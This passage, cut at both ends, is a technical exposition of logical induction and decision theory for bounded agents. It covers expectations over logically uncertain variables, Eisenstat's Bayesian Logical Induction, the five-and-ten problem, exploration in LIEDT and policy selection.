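- "X > 1/2": 0.50
- "X > 3/4": 0.15

They add up to 2.40, so the expectation is 0.60.

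An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. A more obvious definition would divide the range into intervals, multiply the lower end of each by the price of the sentence that X lies in it, and add the results. This sum can be too large if the inductor has not yet learned that X has only one value. For example, if it priced each of four equal intervals at 0.9, the expectation would be 0.9 × (0 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4) = 1.35, although X cannot be above 1.

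The precision on day n is n, so Eₙ(X), the expectation on that day, uses n thresholds. On day 1 it is the price of "X > 0". Using a limited number of thresholds rounds values up. If an inductor with four thresholds were certain that X was 0.6, it would price the first three sentences at 1 and the last at 0, giving an expectation of 0.75. This rounding alone can break additivity. If X and Y are both known to be 0.3, each has an expectation of 0.5 with four thresholds, but their sum, 0.6, has an expectation of 0.75 instead of 1. The rounding error for a single variable is less than 1/n, so it soon becomes small.

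A more serious difficulty is that the definition does not connect the expectation of a sum to the expectations of its parts. The expectation of Z is calculated from the prices of sentences about Z, even if Z is defined as the sum of X and Y. On some day, a logical inductor could therefore have prices like those in the earlier example, where the bets on A and B disagreed with the bets on their average, C. Only the traders can correct such prices.

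### The theorems on expectations

For any fixed variable X, the expectation Eₙ(X) converges to a limit as n grows. The limiting prices define a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms, and the limiting expectation of X is its average value under that distribution. Limiting expectations are therefore exactly additive. This does not help an agent with limited time, because in the limit the inductor also assigns probability 1 to every theorem.

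The more useful results concern sequences of variables X₁, X₂, … for which a program can write out the nth formula in polynomial time. They describe the expectation of the nth variable on day n, when calculating its value may still be far beyond the inductor's reach. The theorem on linearity has three conditions:

- Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are efficiently computable sequences of variables with values between 0 and 1.
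- aₙ and bₙ are bounded sequences of rational numbers. They may depend on the market's prices, in the same continuous way that trades do.
- For every n, the axioms prove that Zₙ = aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ.

Under these conditions,

aₙEₙ(Xₙ) + bₙEₙ(Yₙ) − Eₙ(Zₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

Setting both coefficients to 1 gives additivity for variables whose sum stays below 1. Zₙ can be any formula that provably has the right value, not just an explicit sum, even if the shortest proof is much too long for the deductive process to reach by day n.

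Linearity follows from a theorem about provable bounds, applied to Zₙ − aₙXₙ − bₙYₙ, which is provably zero. The theorem covers any efficiently computable sequence of combinations, such as Yₙ − Xₙ, again with bounded coefficients. If the combination is at least b in every world consistent with the axioms, for every n, then the same combination of expectations eventually stays above b − ε, for any positive ε. Upper bounds and equalities work the same way. Suppose a slow program always outputs at least 0.3, and running it on any particular input would prove this for that input, but no proof covers all inputs. The inductor's expectation for the nth output on day n will still eventually stay above 0.29, long before anyone could run the program.

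For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the difference between the expectation of the nth sentence's 0/1 variable and that sentence's price, which is its probability, provably tends to zero.

The inductor can also make sensible estimates when it finds no pattern. Let Xₙ be one tenth of a digit of π whose position grows so fast with n that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Suppose no rule available to the traders can pick out digits with an average other than 4.5. Then the inductor's expectation of Xₙ on day n approaches 0.45 as n grows. The inductor can start with this average and move to the true value of Xₙ once it has had time to calculate it.

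### Why a lasting gap would be profitable

Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a trading strategy to show that if exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices come to add up to 1. The same strategy explains linearity. Suppose Zₙ is provably ½Xₙ + ½Yₙ, but on infinitely many days the expectation of Zₙ exceeds ½Eₙ(Xₙ) + ½Eₙ(Yₙ) by at least 0.1. A trader can then proceed as follows:

1. On a day with such a gap, sell 1/n of a share in each of the n threshold sentences for Zₙ. This brings in Eₙ(Zₙ) dollars.
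2. Buy 1/(2n) of a share in each threshold sentence for Xₙ and for Yₙ. This costs ½Eₙ(Xₙ) + ½Eₙ(Yₙ) dollars, leaving at least 10 cents.
3. Wait until the deductive process has ruled out every world in which the shares bought and the shares sold differ in value by more than rounding error.
4. Look for the next day with a gap, and start again.

The shares sold are together worth Zₙ rounded up to a multiple of 1/n, and the shares bought are worth at least Zₙ. The trader therefore loses at most 1/n to rounding, which is at most 5 cents from day 20 onwards, so each completed round yields at least 5 cents. During the waiting period, some plausible worlds may still make all the shares sold true and all the shares bought false, which would cost the trader up to 90 cents. It never risks more than that because it finishes each round before starting another. Its profits have no upper limit, so it exploits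 the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot have such gaps on infinitely many days. If the gap is in the other direction, the trader makes the opposite trades.

To keep the strategy continuous, the size of the trade has to rise gradually from zero as the gap widens, instead of jumping when the gap reaches 10 cents. This makes the proof longer but does not change the idea.

The trader does not have to prove that Zₙ equals ½Xₙ + ½Yₙ before it starts trading. The criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including one that has this relation built in without any justification. Many other traders have false relations built in, and these lose money. The inductor in effect uses traders' profits to learn which relations to respect, so it can respect a relation before it has a proof.

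*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, set a condition on triples of sentences. Logical induction implies this condition and extends it to every linear relation that a program can list quickly.

### Conditional prices

For a sentence A with a positive price, the conditional price Pₙ(S | A) is the usual ratio, Pₙ(S and A) / Pₙ(A), capped at 1. The cap is needed because the inductor may not yet have learned that "S and A" cannot be more probable than A. If it priced "S and A" at 0.12 and A at 0.01, the ratio without the cap would be 12.

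Despite such early errors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors are closed under conditioning. The prices conditional on A form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus A. All the theorems above therefore apply to conditional expectations, which one calculates by averaging the conditional prices of the threshold sentences. The result also holds if the inductor conditions on a list of sentences that grows by one each day. One could even start with an inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and add them all by conditioning.

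The result is vacuous if the axioms refute A. Adding A to the deductive process then eventually leaves no plausible worlds, so no trader can count as exploiting the market, and any prices would satisfy the criterion. This happens when an agent conditions on an action it provably will not take.

Even when A is consistent with the axioms, a low price for A magnifies errors. If Pₙ(A) is 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the price of "S and A" changes the conditional price by 0.5. This problem fades for a fixed A, because the price of a sentence that the axioms do not refute has a limit above zero. But an agent that faces a new decision every day conditions on a different sentence each time, and the prices of those sentences may shrink towards zero, a case the closure theorem does not cover.

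### Expectations of later expectations

A logical inductor is itself a program, so its future prices are also logically uncertain variables, and it can have expectations about them. Let f(n) be a day later than n, given by a rule that a program can calculate in a time polynomial in f(n). Let Lₙ be the expectation that the inductor will have for Xₙ on day f(n). For any efficiently computable sequence of variables Xₙ,

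Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(Lₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

The inductor's current expectation therefore comes to match what it now expects its later expectation to be. For 0/1 variables, this gives the theorem of no expected net update, under which the current price of a sentence comes to match its expected later price. For example, suppose an inductor that has learned this pattern prices S at 0.3 and is sure that its later price will be either 0.1 or 0.9. It must then give the lower price a probability of 3/4 and the higher one 1/4, since ¾ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.9 = 0.3. A logical inductor has this property with respect to its own further calculations, as Bayesians do with respect to evidence they have not yet seen.

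A related theorem concerns self-trust. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later price for that sentence being above p, is at least about p. The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p, because the theorem would be false otherwise. Let S be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, S is false, so the inductor should not give S a probability of 0.5 conditional on such a price. With the continuous weight, the inductor conditions only on the later price being roughly in a certain range, and its conditional probability for S stays near 0.5.

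These theorems are about beliefs, and they leave open whether an agent should want its later self to choose its actions. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, an agent might give "the digit is even" a probability of ½ and expect its later probability to be 0 or 1 with equal chance. The expected later probability is then also ½, and the agent trusts the later calculation completely. An updateless agent would still want its later self to pay after proving that the digit is even.

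### What the theorems leave unconstrained

Linearity is a property of the limit, so no finite run of prices can violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, one could price all the threshold sentences for X and Y at 0 and all those for their sum at 1, every day for the first million years. An agent choosing between two actions on day 500 therefore cannot infer from linearity that the additivity error is smaller than the difference between the actions.

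There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin ε, and output a day after which the theorem's price would stay above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence S is provable by searching for a proof of S while also searching, across values of ε, for a day after the program's output on which the price of S is 1 − ε or lower. If S is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for some ε. No program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can compute these waiting times.

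The same argument applies to linearity. Let X be the constant 1 and let Z be the 0/1 variable for S. Then "Z = X" is provable exactly when S is, so a computable bound on the time it takes to close the gap between their expectations would also decide provability.

The restriction to efficiently computable sequences matters as well. On day n, the algorithm's market has positive prices for only finitely many sentences, all of which appear in the trades of the first n traders. Every other sentence has a default price of zero, and so does its negation. If Z is a long definition of the number 1, its threshold sentences may all still have the default price, which makes its expectation 0, while the constant 1 written in the ordinary way may have an expectation close to 1. Such pairs exist on every day. Linearity rules out only an efficient way of listing one for each day, forever, because a trader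 could use the list to make money.

An agent's expected utility for an action may thus be zero merely because no trader has dealt in the relevant sentences. The criterion contains no rule for filling in these prices consistently. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it searches for prices by brute force and cannot focus on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical.

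### Learning values from repeated decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from decisions rather than prices for sentences. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. In each problem, it chooses one option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards of the options it did not choose are undefined.

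The theory requires that the agent not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, and that it take account of every hypothesis in some class, such as all those computable within a given time. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each problem. If the promised reward exceeds the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

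For example, suppose that on each round the agent can take either a remote binary digit of π or a known amount x. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. Taking x always earns the promised amount, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses always recommend the digit and promise slightly less than ½. If the agent cannot predict the digits, these hypotheses do better than they promise when tested, so the agent's estimates must also approach at least ½. Because the agent must not overestimate, it must earn about the larger of x and ½ on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below ½ and taking x when x is above ½, on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

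This approach avoids some contradictions that arise when an agent knows the value of every option. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which one option gives a reward of ½ for certain, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that predicted it would choose the first option would value the second at 1 and switch to it, making the prediction wrong. Their agent instead learns from the rewards it has received. Choosing the second option always gives 0, so the agent learns to choose the first and to estimate its reward as ½.

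The theory puts much less structure on expectations than logical induction does. The agent estimates only the reward of the option it chooses, so it need not have estimates for A, B and A + B at the same time, and the theory does not require additivity. The agent learns to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their average reward, and averages are additive, so its estimates of such lotteries will eventually be consistent with additivity. But it has no estimate for an action it does not take, and UDT 1.0 needs one for every available action.

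## Extending coherent beliefs to sentences not yet priced

An agent that uses a logical inductor can have expectations about actions it does not take, as long as the market prices the relevant sentences. An updateless agent also needs prices for sentences that describe the situations it might find itself in, because it weighs its responses by the prior probability of those situations. For a bounded agent, the market starts to price these sentences only long after the agent needs the prices.

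### The problem of size

An agent with unlimited computing power changes its mind only when it observes something new, so its observations fully describe its situation. A bounded agent can also change its mind by thinking. Two chess players may know the same rules and look at the same board, but only one has noticed the mate in three. A list of known facts would not capture this difference because, as Demski and colleagues point out, an agent's knowledge also includes the particular inferences it makes from those facts. They therefore replace the observation with the agent's entire list of beliefs. A policy becomes a function from belief states to actions, and a policy-point pairs one exact belief state with an action.

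Garrabrant and colleagues picture a logical inductor's beliefs as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Each day the inductor fills in prices for finitely many cells of a new column. A sentence that writes out a whole column contains every sentence priced that day, so it is longer than any of them and cannot be one of them. If the inductor prices 1,000 sentences averaging 50 characters, a sentence listing those prices has more than 50,000 characters.

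A short sentence can refer to the same column by calling it "the output of the market's program on day n". But that description does not specify any of the prices, and an updateless agent has to tell apart the columns it might end up with.

The market prices longer sentences as time goes on. By day 500 it may have priced a sentence that lists its prices on day 5, but the decision that depended on that sentence is long past, and the sentence that lists its prices on day 500 has no price yet. Until the market prices such a sentence, the standard algorithm leaves it at the default price of zero. All the weights in the updateless agent's calculation are then zero, so the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

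### Eisenstat's construction

Sam Eisenstat proposed a method for filling in the missing prices and called it Bayesian Logical Induction. It was unpublished when Demski and colleagues outlined it in an appendix in March 2025, and no fuller account seems to have appeared since.

Eisenstat starts with a logical inductor Q whose prices are propositionally coherent on every day. The basic criterion guarantees this only in the limit. *Universal Inductors*, a post that followed the logical induction paper, describes inductors with the stronger property. Each day's beliefs form a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, in which the nth digit gives the truth value of the nth basic sentence. The probabilities of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" are therefore coherent from the first day. These inductors start with no axioms and acquire those of arithmetic by conditioning.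 According to the post, which gives no proof, a construction similar to the original one produces them.

Propositional coherence is assumed here, since betting alone does not produce it. According to *Market Logic I*, logical induction in general yields classical probabilities only because it assumes classical logic. An early draft of the theory built in this assumption through a trading rule. In a simple case, anyone who owns a share of S and a share of "not S" can exchange the pair for $1. If the shares cost 40 and 50 cents, traders can gain 10 cents by buying and exchanging a pair, and their buying raises the prices until they total $1. Eisenstat has privately formulated a version of the theory based on intuitionistic logic, in which the two prices need not add up to $1.

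On each day, the sentences that the market prices are called small, and the rest are called large. In the standard algorithm, a sentence is small if any of the traders considered so far buys or sells it. Eisenstat needs to be able to reprice the large sentences however he likes without making the market exploitable. An efficiently computable trader can deal in only polynomially many sentences a day, so Demski and colleagues require the number of small sentences to grow faster than any polynomial. The small sentences must also eventually include the ones each trader deals in, which the standard algorithm ensures by taking another trader into account each day.

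Prices can take infinitely many values, so the construction rounds each day's price list to one of a finite set of lists. Rounding each price separately could break propositional coherence. If exactly one of three sentences is true and each has a price of 1/3, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 three times, which adds to 0.9 rather than 1. Each allowed list must therefore be coherent as a whole, such as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For three such sentences priced in tenths, there are 66 allowed lists.

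The rounding must also become finer quickly. Suppose a market always used whole cents, and one third of a long series of unpredictable sentences were true. The market would have to price them at 33 or 34 cents, and traders could profit forever from the difference between that price and one third of a dollar. The appendix does not specify how quickly the rounding must become finer.

Let q be a possible price list written out in full, and let q(S) be the price of S on that list. The sentence "Qₙ = q" means that q is the rounded list for day n. The new inductor, P, must meet four constraints:

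1. If S is small on day n, Pₙ(S) is the rounded price of S in Qₙ.
2. If day m is later than day n, Pₙ(S | Qₘ = q) = q(S).
3. If the condition specifies lists for several later days, the price of S is its price on the latest list.
4. Pₙ₋₁(S) is the sum, over all allowed lists q, of Pₙ₋₁(Qₙ = q) × q(S).

Under the second constraint, the agent defers completely to its later prices. If it supposes that it will price S at 0.7 on day m, it prices S at 0.7 now. If it also supposes that it will price S at 0.4 on some day before m, the third constraint keeps the price at 0.7, so the agent assumes that further thought never loses information. The fourth constraint makes today's price an average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. Since a tautology has price 1 in every allowed list, this constraint also forces the weights to add up to 1.

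It takes two steps to show that each change of belief is a Bayesian update. Suppose q turns out to be the list for day n + 1. By the first constraint, the new price of a small sentence S is q(S). By the second, the old price of S conditional on "Qₙ₊₁ = q" was also q(S). Therefore

Pₙ₊₁(S) = Pₙ(S | Qₙ₊₁ = q)

The agent's beliefs change exactly as if it had observed the sentence "Qₙ₊₁ = q" and updated on it. In an ordinary logical inductor, prices also move because traders have had more time to compute, and no single sentence represents what the inductor has learned. Eisenstat's construction provides such a sentence, which gives UDT a set of possible observations to use. It also makes each day's price equal the expected price for the next day, which an ordinary logical inductor achieves only in the limit.

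P is still a logical inductor because it differs from Q only in the rounding and the prices of large sentences, and neither difference gives a trader unlimited profit. However, P becomes certain of "Qₙ = q" on day n, and this sentence will eventually be small, so Q has to learn it too. Q's deductive process must therefore include every such sentence, which restricts the inductors that Eisenstat can start from.

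### A sentence priced at 0.5

Suppose S has a price of 0.5 today, and there are only two possible lists for tomorrow, one with S at 0.2 and the other with S at 0.8. If w is the weight on the lower price, the fourth constraint requires

w × 0.2 + (1 − w) × 0.8 = 0.5

so w must be 1/2. The second constraint then determines the probability of each combination:

| | Price falls to 0.2 | Price rises to 0.8 | Total |
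|---|---|---|---|
| S is true | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| S is false | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the price rises, Bayes' rule gives S a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is the new price.

The same weights have to work for every sentence. Suppose another sentence, T, has a price of 0.9 on the list where S has the lower price, and 0.3 on the other list. T's price today must then be 0.6. If the market prices T at 0.7 today, these two lists cannot be the only possibilities.

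The equation can also give a price for a sentence that is large today but will be small tomorrow. If the two lists price such a sentence at 0.4 and 0.7, its price today must be 0.55. The agent gets a price for the sentence a day early, using only its beliefs about its own future prices.

### Certainty that nothing will change

Now suppose the price of S might also stay at 0.5. The weights are then no longer unique. The agent can give any weight w between 0 and 1/2 to a fall, the same weight to a rise, and the remaining 1 − 2w to no change. At w = 0, the agent is certain that the price won't change.

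This solution is always available. Demski and colleagues note that the constraints allow P to put all its weight on tomorrow's list being the same as today's. The average of tomorrow's prices is then just today's price, so the equation balances for every sentence. But any change in price then has probability zero, so the ratio that defines a price conditional on that change is 0/0. One can still stipulate that the conditional price of S is 0.8 if its price rises to 0.8, but the agent's other prices no longer imply this. An updateless agent that used these weights would consider only the possibility that further thought never changes its beliefs, and would give no weight to its responses in any other belief state.

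The market's small prices will probably disagree with these weights. Let R be the sentence "the price of S will change tomorrow", which is short enough for the market to price. A logical inductor can be wrong about R on some days, but it must eventually learn that its prices change. It might therefore price R at 0.9, although P's large prices leave no chance of a change.

The four constraints do not rule out this conflict. The second sets the price of R, conditional on tomorrow's list being the same as today's, to R's price in that list, 0.9. But if the list is the same, R is false. An ordinary logical inductor does not need to be coherent about such large sentences, but Bayesian Logical Induction is an attempt to make beliefs about them coherent, so Demski and colleagues regard it as incomplete.

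One possible repair is to allow only lists that correctly price sentences about their own contents. Suppose the market prices "tomorrow's price of S will be above 0.6" at 0.3 today. The list with S at 0.8 would have to price this sentence at 1, and the lists with S at 0.2 and 0.5 would have to price it at 0. The fourth constraint would then force a weight of 0.3 on a rise, and so 0.3 on a fall and 0.4 on no change.

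No list can price every sentence about itself correctly, because a sentence such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5" is false if its price is 1 and true if its price is 0. A workable rule could require only approximate accuracy, and the appendix does not propose such a rule.

### A version without rounding

Demski and colleagues also wanted to avoid rounding. Without it, tomorrow's list can be any point in a space with one dimension for each small sentence, and every exact list may have probability zero. They therefore consider the probability that tomorrow's list is within a small distance ε of q, and replace the sum in the fourth constraint with an integral over all q:

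Pₙ₋₁(S) = lim (ε → 0) ∫ Pₙ₋₁(d(q, Qₙ) ≤ ε) × Pₙ₋₁(S | d(q, Qₙ) ≤ ε) dq

Here Qₙ is the exact list for day n, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. To compare two prices x and y for one sentence, let m be the price halfway between them. The distance is the average of K(x, m) and K(y, m), where

K(x, m) = x × log(x/m) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − m))

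The average is about 0.28 for prices of 0.2 and 0.8, using base-2 logarithms. Most authors take its square root before calling it a distance. Demski and colleagues omit the root, which does not affect the limit. They also do not explain how to apply the measure to a whole list, whose sentences may overlap.

The limit as written is zero for every sentence. By the definition of conditional probability, the product inside the integral is the probability that S is true and tomorrow's list is within ε of q. Each possible list for tomorrow therefore contributes to the integral only through the q within ε of it. The volume of that region goes to zero as ε does, and so does the integral.

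The earlier example, with S at 0.2 or 0.8 tomorrow, makes this concrete. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance be the ordinary difference between two prices, and let ε be 0.01. The integrand is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 between 0.19 and 0.21, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 between 0.79 and 0.81. Elsewhere it is zero. The integral is therefore

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.01

although today's price is 0.5. With ε at 0.001 it would be 0.001. In the limit, the equation requires even a tautology to have a price of 0, which contradicts propositional coherence.

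The formula seems to be missing a division by the volume of the region. Dividing by its width of 0.02 gives the right answer, 0.5. This correction needs care near prices of 0 and 1, where the edge of the space cuts off part of the region, and the region's width under the Jensen–Shannon distance also depends on the price. It would be simpler to require that

Pₙ₋₁(S) = Eₙ₋₁(Qₙ(S))

where E is the expectation and tomorrow's price of S is a random variable. This avoids volumes altogether, but it relies on the agent already having sensible expectations about random variables. The solution in which prices never change also satisfies it.

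### Future prices and utility

Eisenstat's constraints make the agent's beliefs about its future prices consistent with its present prices, but they constrain beliefs about quantities such as utility much less. This is partly because propositional logic treats a sentence with a quantifier, such as "for every x", as a single unit with no internal structure. In the notation of Garrabrant and colleagues, "u > 1/2" abbreviates such a sentence, so propositional logic does not connect it even with "u > 1/4". A list with prices of 0.8 for "u > 1/2" and 0.3 for "u > 1/4" is propositionally coherent, although utility cannot exceed 1/2 without exceeding 1/4.

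The fourth constraint does not correct such errors either. Suppose every possible list for tomorrow implies an expectation of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.8 for A + B. Today's expectations must then be the same, so they also miss additivity by 0.1. In general, if the agent calculates expectations from a fixed set of threshold sentences, today's additivity error is the weighted average of tomorrow's possible errors. If these are 0.1 and −0.1 with equal weight, they cancel and today's expectations are additive, but the agent's expectations conditional on either list still miss additivity by 0.1.

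None of the four constraints is about actions. A sentence of the form "when my beliefs are q, I do a" contains the whole list q, so it is large as well. The constraints specify the price of "u > 1/2" conditional on the agent having beliefs q, but they barely restrict its price conditional on the agent having a policy of doing a when it has those beliefs. Demski and colleagues therefore add real-value coherence and universal instantiation to their conjecture. Universal instantiation requires the agent to believe each instance of a general statement at least as strongly as the statement itself.

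## Why conditioning on one's own policy is hard

A UDT 1.0 agent compares E(u | I do a) across all its available actions, but it will take only one of them. If it can predict which one, it gives the others probabilities close to zero, and prices that otherwise look sensible can then imply almost any expected utility for those actions. The agent chooses by comparing these estimates, but it can only ever check the one for the action it takes.

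### The five-and-ten problem

Scott Garrabrant gives a simple example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Each day an agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It uses a logical inductor's prices to calculate its expected utility given each action, and takes the action with the higher value. With some logical inductors, the agent takes $5 forever instead of settling on $10.

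To show this, Garrabrant gives one trader nearly all the money in the market. The trader spends it on conditional contracts, which lapse with a full refund if their condition is false. (A trader can bet on S given A by buying one share of "S and A" and selling c shares of A, where c is the conditional price. Together the two trades cost nothing, and neither share pays anything if A is false.) The trader bets enough to set E(u | I take $5) at 5 and E(u | I take $10) at, say, 0, so the agent takes $5. The contracts about taking $5 prove accurate and those about taking $10 lapse, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

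Other traders cannot correct the price. A trader that bets that taking $10 yields $10 also gets a refund, so it never earns enough to outweigh the rich trader. The market still satisfies the logical induction criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits from bets whose condition never comes true.

This particular mistake can be fixed. Utility is defined as the amount taken, so there is a short proof that taking $10 yields $10. As a commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out, an inductor will choose correctly if it is propositionally coherent and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But the example represents decisions whose consequences the agent cannot prove and has to estimate from experience, and the agent has no experience of actions it never takes.

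An agent can choose badly even when its conditional expectations are accurate. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Suppose the agent above would take $10 only when damaged in this way, and the repair costs $20. Then E(u | I take $10) is −$10, which gives the agent a reason to keep taking $5. That expectation includes the cost of repairing the damage that would have caused the agent to take $10, but the agent needs to know what taking $10 would lead to.

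### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent try every action now and then. A rule known as LIEDT, short for logical inductor evidential decision theory, does this with a self-referential sentence. On day n, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Form the sentence S, "the price of this sentence on day n is below ε", where ε is a small number such as 0.01.
2. If S is true, explore by taking the action that the inductor considers least likely given S.
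3. If S is false, calculate E(u | I do a) for each action and take the one with the highest value.

The price of S converges to ε, just as the price of the similar sentence that refers to 50 cents converges to 50 cents. S is true on about a fraction ε of days, and the inductor cannot predict which days. In the long run, an agent with m actions takes each one on at least about ε/m of days, so no action's probability shrinks to zero. LIEDT is not updateless, because it feeds its observations to the inductor before choosing, but it uses the same kind of conditional expectation as UDT 1.0.

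In the five-and-ten problem with ε = 0.01, the agent now takes $10 on at least roughly one day in 200. On those days the rich trader loses money when its contracts come due, while traders with accurate estimates gain. The agent eventually takes $10 on all but a small fraction of days.

Exploration applies to terrible actions too. An agent that takes an irreversibly disastrous action with probability 1/200 at each decision has about a 63 per cent chance of taking it within 200 decisions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that such an agent would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. He would rather have agents experiment only when they judge the information to be worth the risk. But then an agent that wrongly believes a good action is disastrous would never find out.

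Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action reliably. Let p be the inductor's price today for "I take $5", and suppose the agent receives an extra $100 × p whatever it does. If it reliably took $5, p would be close to 1 and it would earn about $105 a day. If it reliably took $10, it would earn little more than $10. But by the time it chooses, p is a number it can look up, so its conditional expectations approach

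E(u | I take $5) = 5 + 100p

E(u | I take $10) = 10 + 100p

and it takes $10. Exploration only reinforces the habit. On the rare days when the agent unexpectedly takes $5, p is already low, so it earns about $5 less than usual. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards an agent for being expected to take the smaller sum. Here the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent.

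The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose a LIEDT agent plays against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent cannot foresee the agent's exploratory defections, so it does not punish them, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too.

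### A bonus that depends on another branch

In the examples so far, the agent misjudges an action given what it has actually observed. Garrabrant's other obstacle, which he calls the lack of updatelessness for computations, arises when an action helps only in situations where the agent has observed something else.

Each round has a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b when it chooses between $5 and $10. A predictor does not know b, but is otherwise far more powerful and knows what the agent would do in either case. If b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 if b had been 0. The four policies earn:

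| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 if b is 0, $10 if b is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take $10 if b is 0, $5 if b is 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that has updated on b always takes $10. If b is 0, there is no bonus to win. If b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0, which it can no longer affect. Exploration does not help, because when the agent tries taking $5 with b at 0, it earns $5 and sees no benefit.

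Garrabrant argues that such cases are common. For example, someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing hurts them socially, so that a refusal would give nothing away if they did have a secret. The problem also affects whether an agent would want to keep its own decision procedure. An agent that hasn't yet worked out b, and foresees taking $10 in both cases, would want to commit to taking $5 if b is 0.

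An updateless agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior could avoid this, but a logical inductor has no such prior to return to. Garrabrant writes that universal inductors were an attempt to provide one but do not work for this purpose.

### Letting an earlier market choose the policy

By the time LIEDT chooses, the price p or the bit b is already fixed. *Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, proposes that the agent explore in a way others can predict, so that it can learn what happens when it reliably takes an action. But if the agent's own inductor can also predict the exploration, the other actions again have probabilities near zero. To avoid this, the post proposes that the agent choose using its inductor's prices from a much earlier day. The exploration is unpredictable at those prices, but anyone who has computed for longer can predict what the agent will do.

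The post also recommends exploring policies instead of single actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperated would invite defection and so learn to defect. It could instead try a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. This gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, and two NicerBots can move towards full cooperation. But a LIEDT opponent would still defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent might reward the agent only for trying even more generous policies.

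Demski developed the idea into a general procedure in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). To act on day n, the agent does the following:

1. Run the inductor up to an earlier day, f(n). For example, the market of day 1,000 might make the choice for day 1,000,000.
2. List some policies, each of them a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action.
3. Use the prices of day f(n) to estimate the expected utility given each policy, and choose the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploration.
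4. Run the inductor up to day n, give its prices to the chosen program and take the action it returns.

A program can be short even if the price list it will read is enormous, so the early market can price a sentence such as "I use program 7". Demski assumes an inductor that resists traders with exponential running time, so that its early prices for sentences about day n are good enough. The list of policies also has to grow slowly, because otherwise the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one the market had overvalued. Slower growth gives traders time to profit by betting against the top-ranked policies, which corrects the estimates.

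The procedure solves the original five-and-ten problem because the agent explores policies and learns what each one earns. In the version with the extra $100 × p, the early market can factor in that always taking $5 will raise p almost to 1. Similarly, if the early market cannot yet predict b, it can choose the policy that earns $57.50. When Omega bases counterfactual mugging on a digit of π, the agent learns to pay, provided the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(n).

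Policy selection also handles a case in which conditioning on an observation causes trouble. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gives probability 0.4 per cent to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, may send a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the letter arrives, refusing implies a scandal and paying implies that there is none, so an agent that conditions on its action pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. Before any letter arrives, the policies have these expected losses:

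- Pay if asked: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Refuse if asked: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The probability of a scandal is the same under both policies, so the early market has no reason to recommend paying.

Demski nevertheless called policy selection "just a dirty trick", because how well it works depends on f. If the market used to choose the policy is too early, its estimates are arbitrary, and if it is too late, its prices already reflect the facts that the agent should ignore. His results describe only the agent's long-run behavior and don't show how to choose f. The agent also cannot reconsider its policy after thinking further, unless the program it chose happens to do so.

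### Troll Bridge

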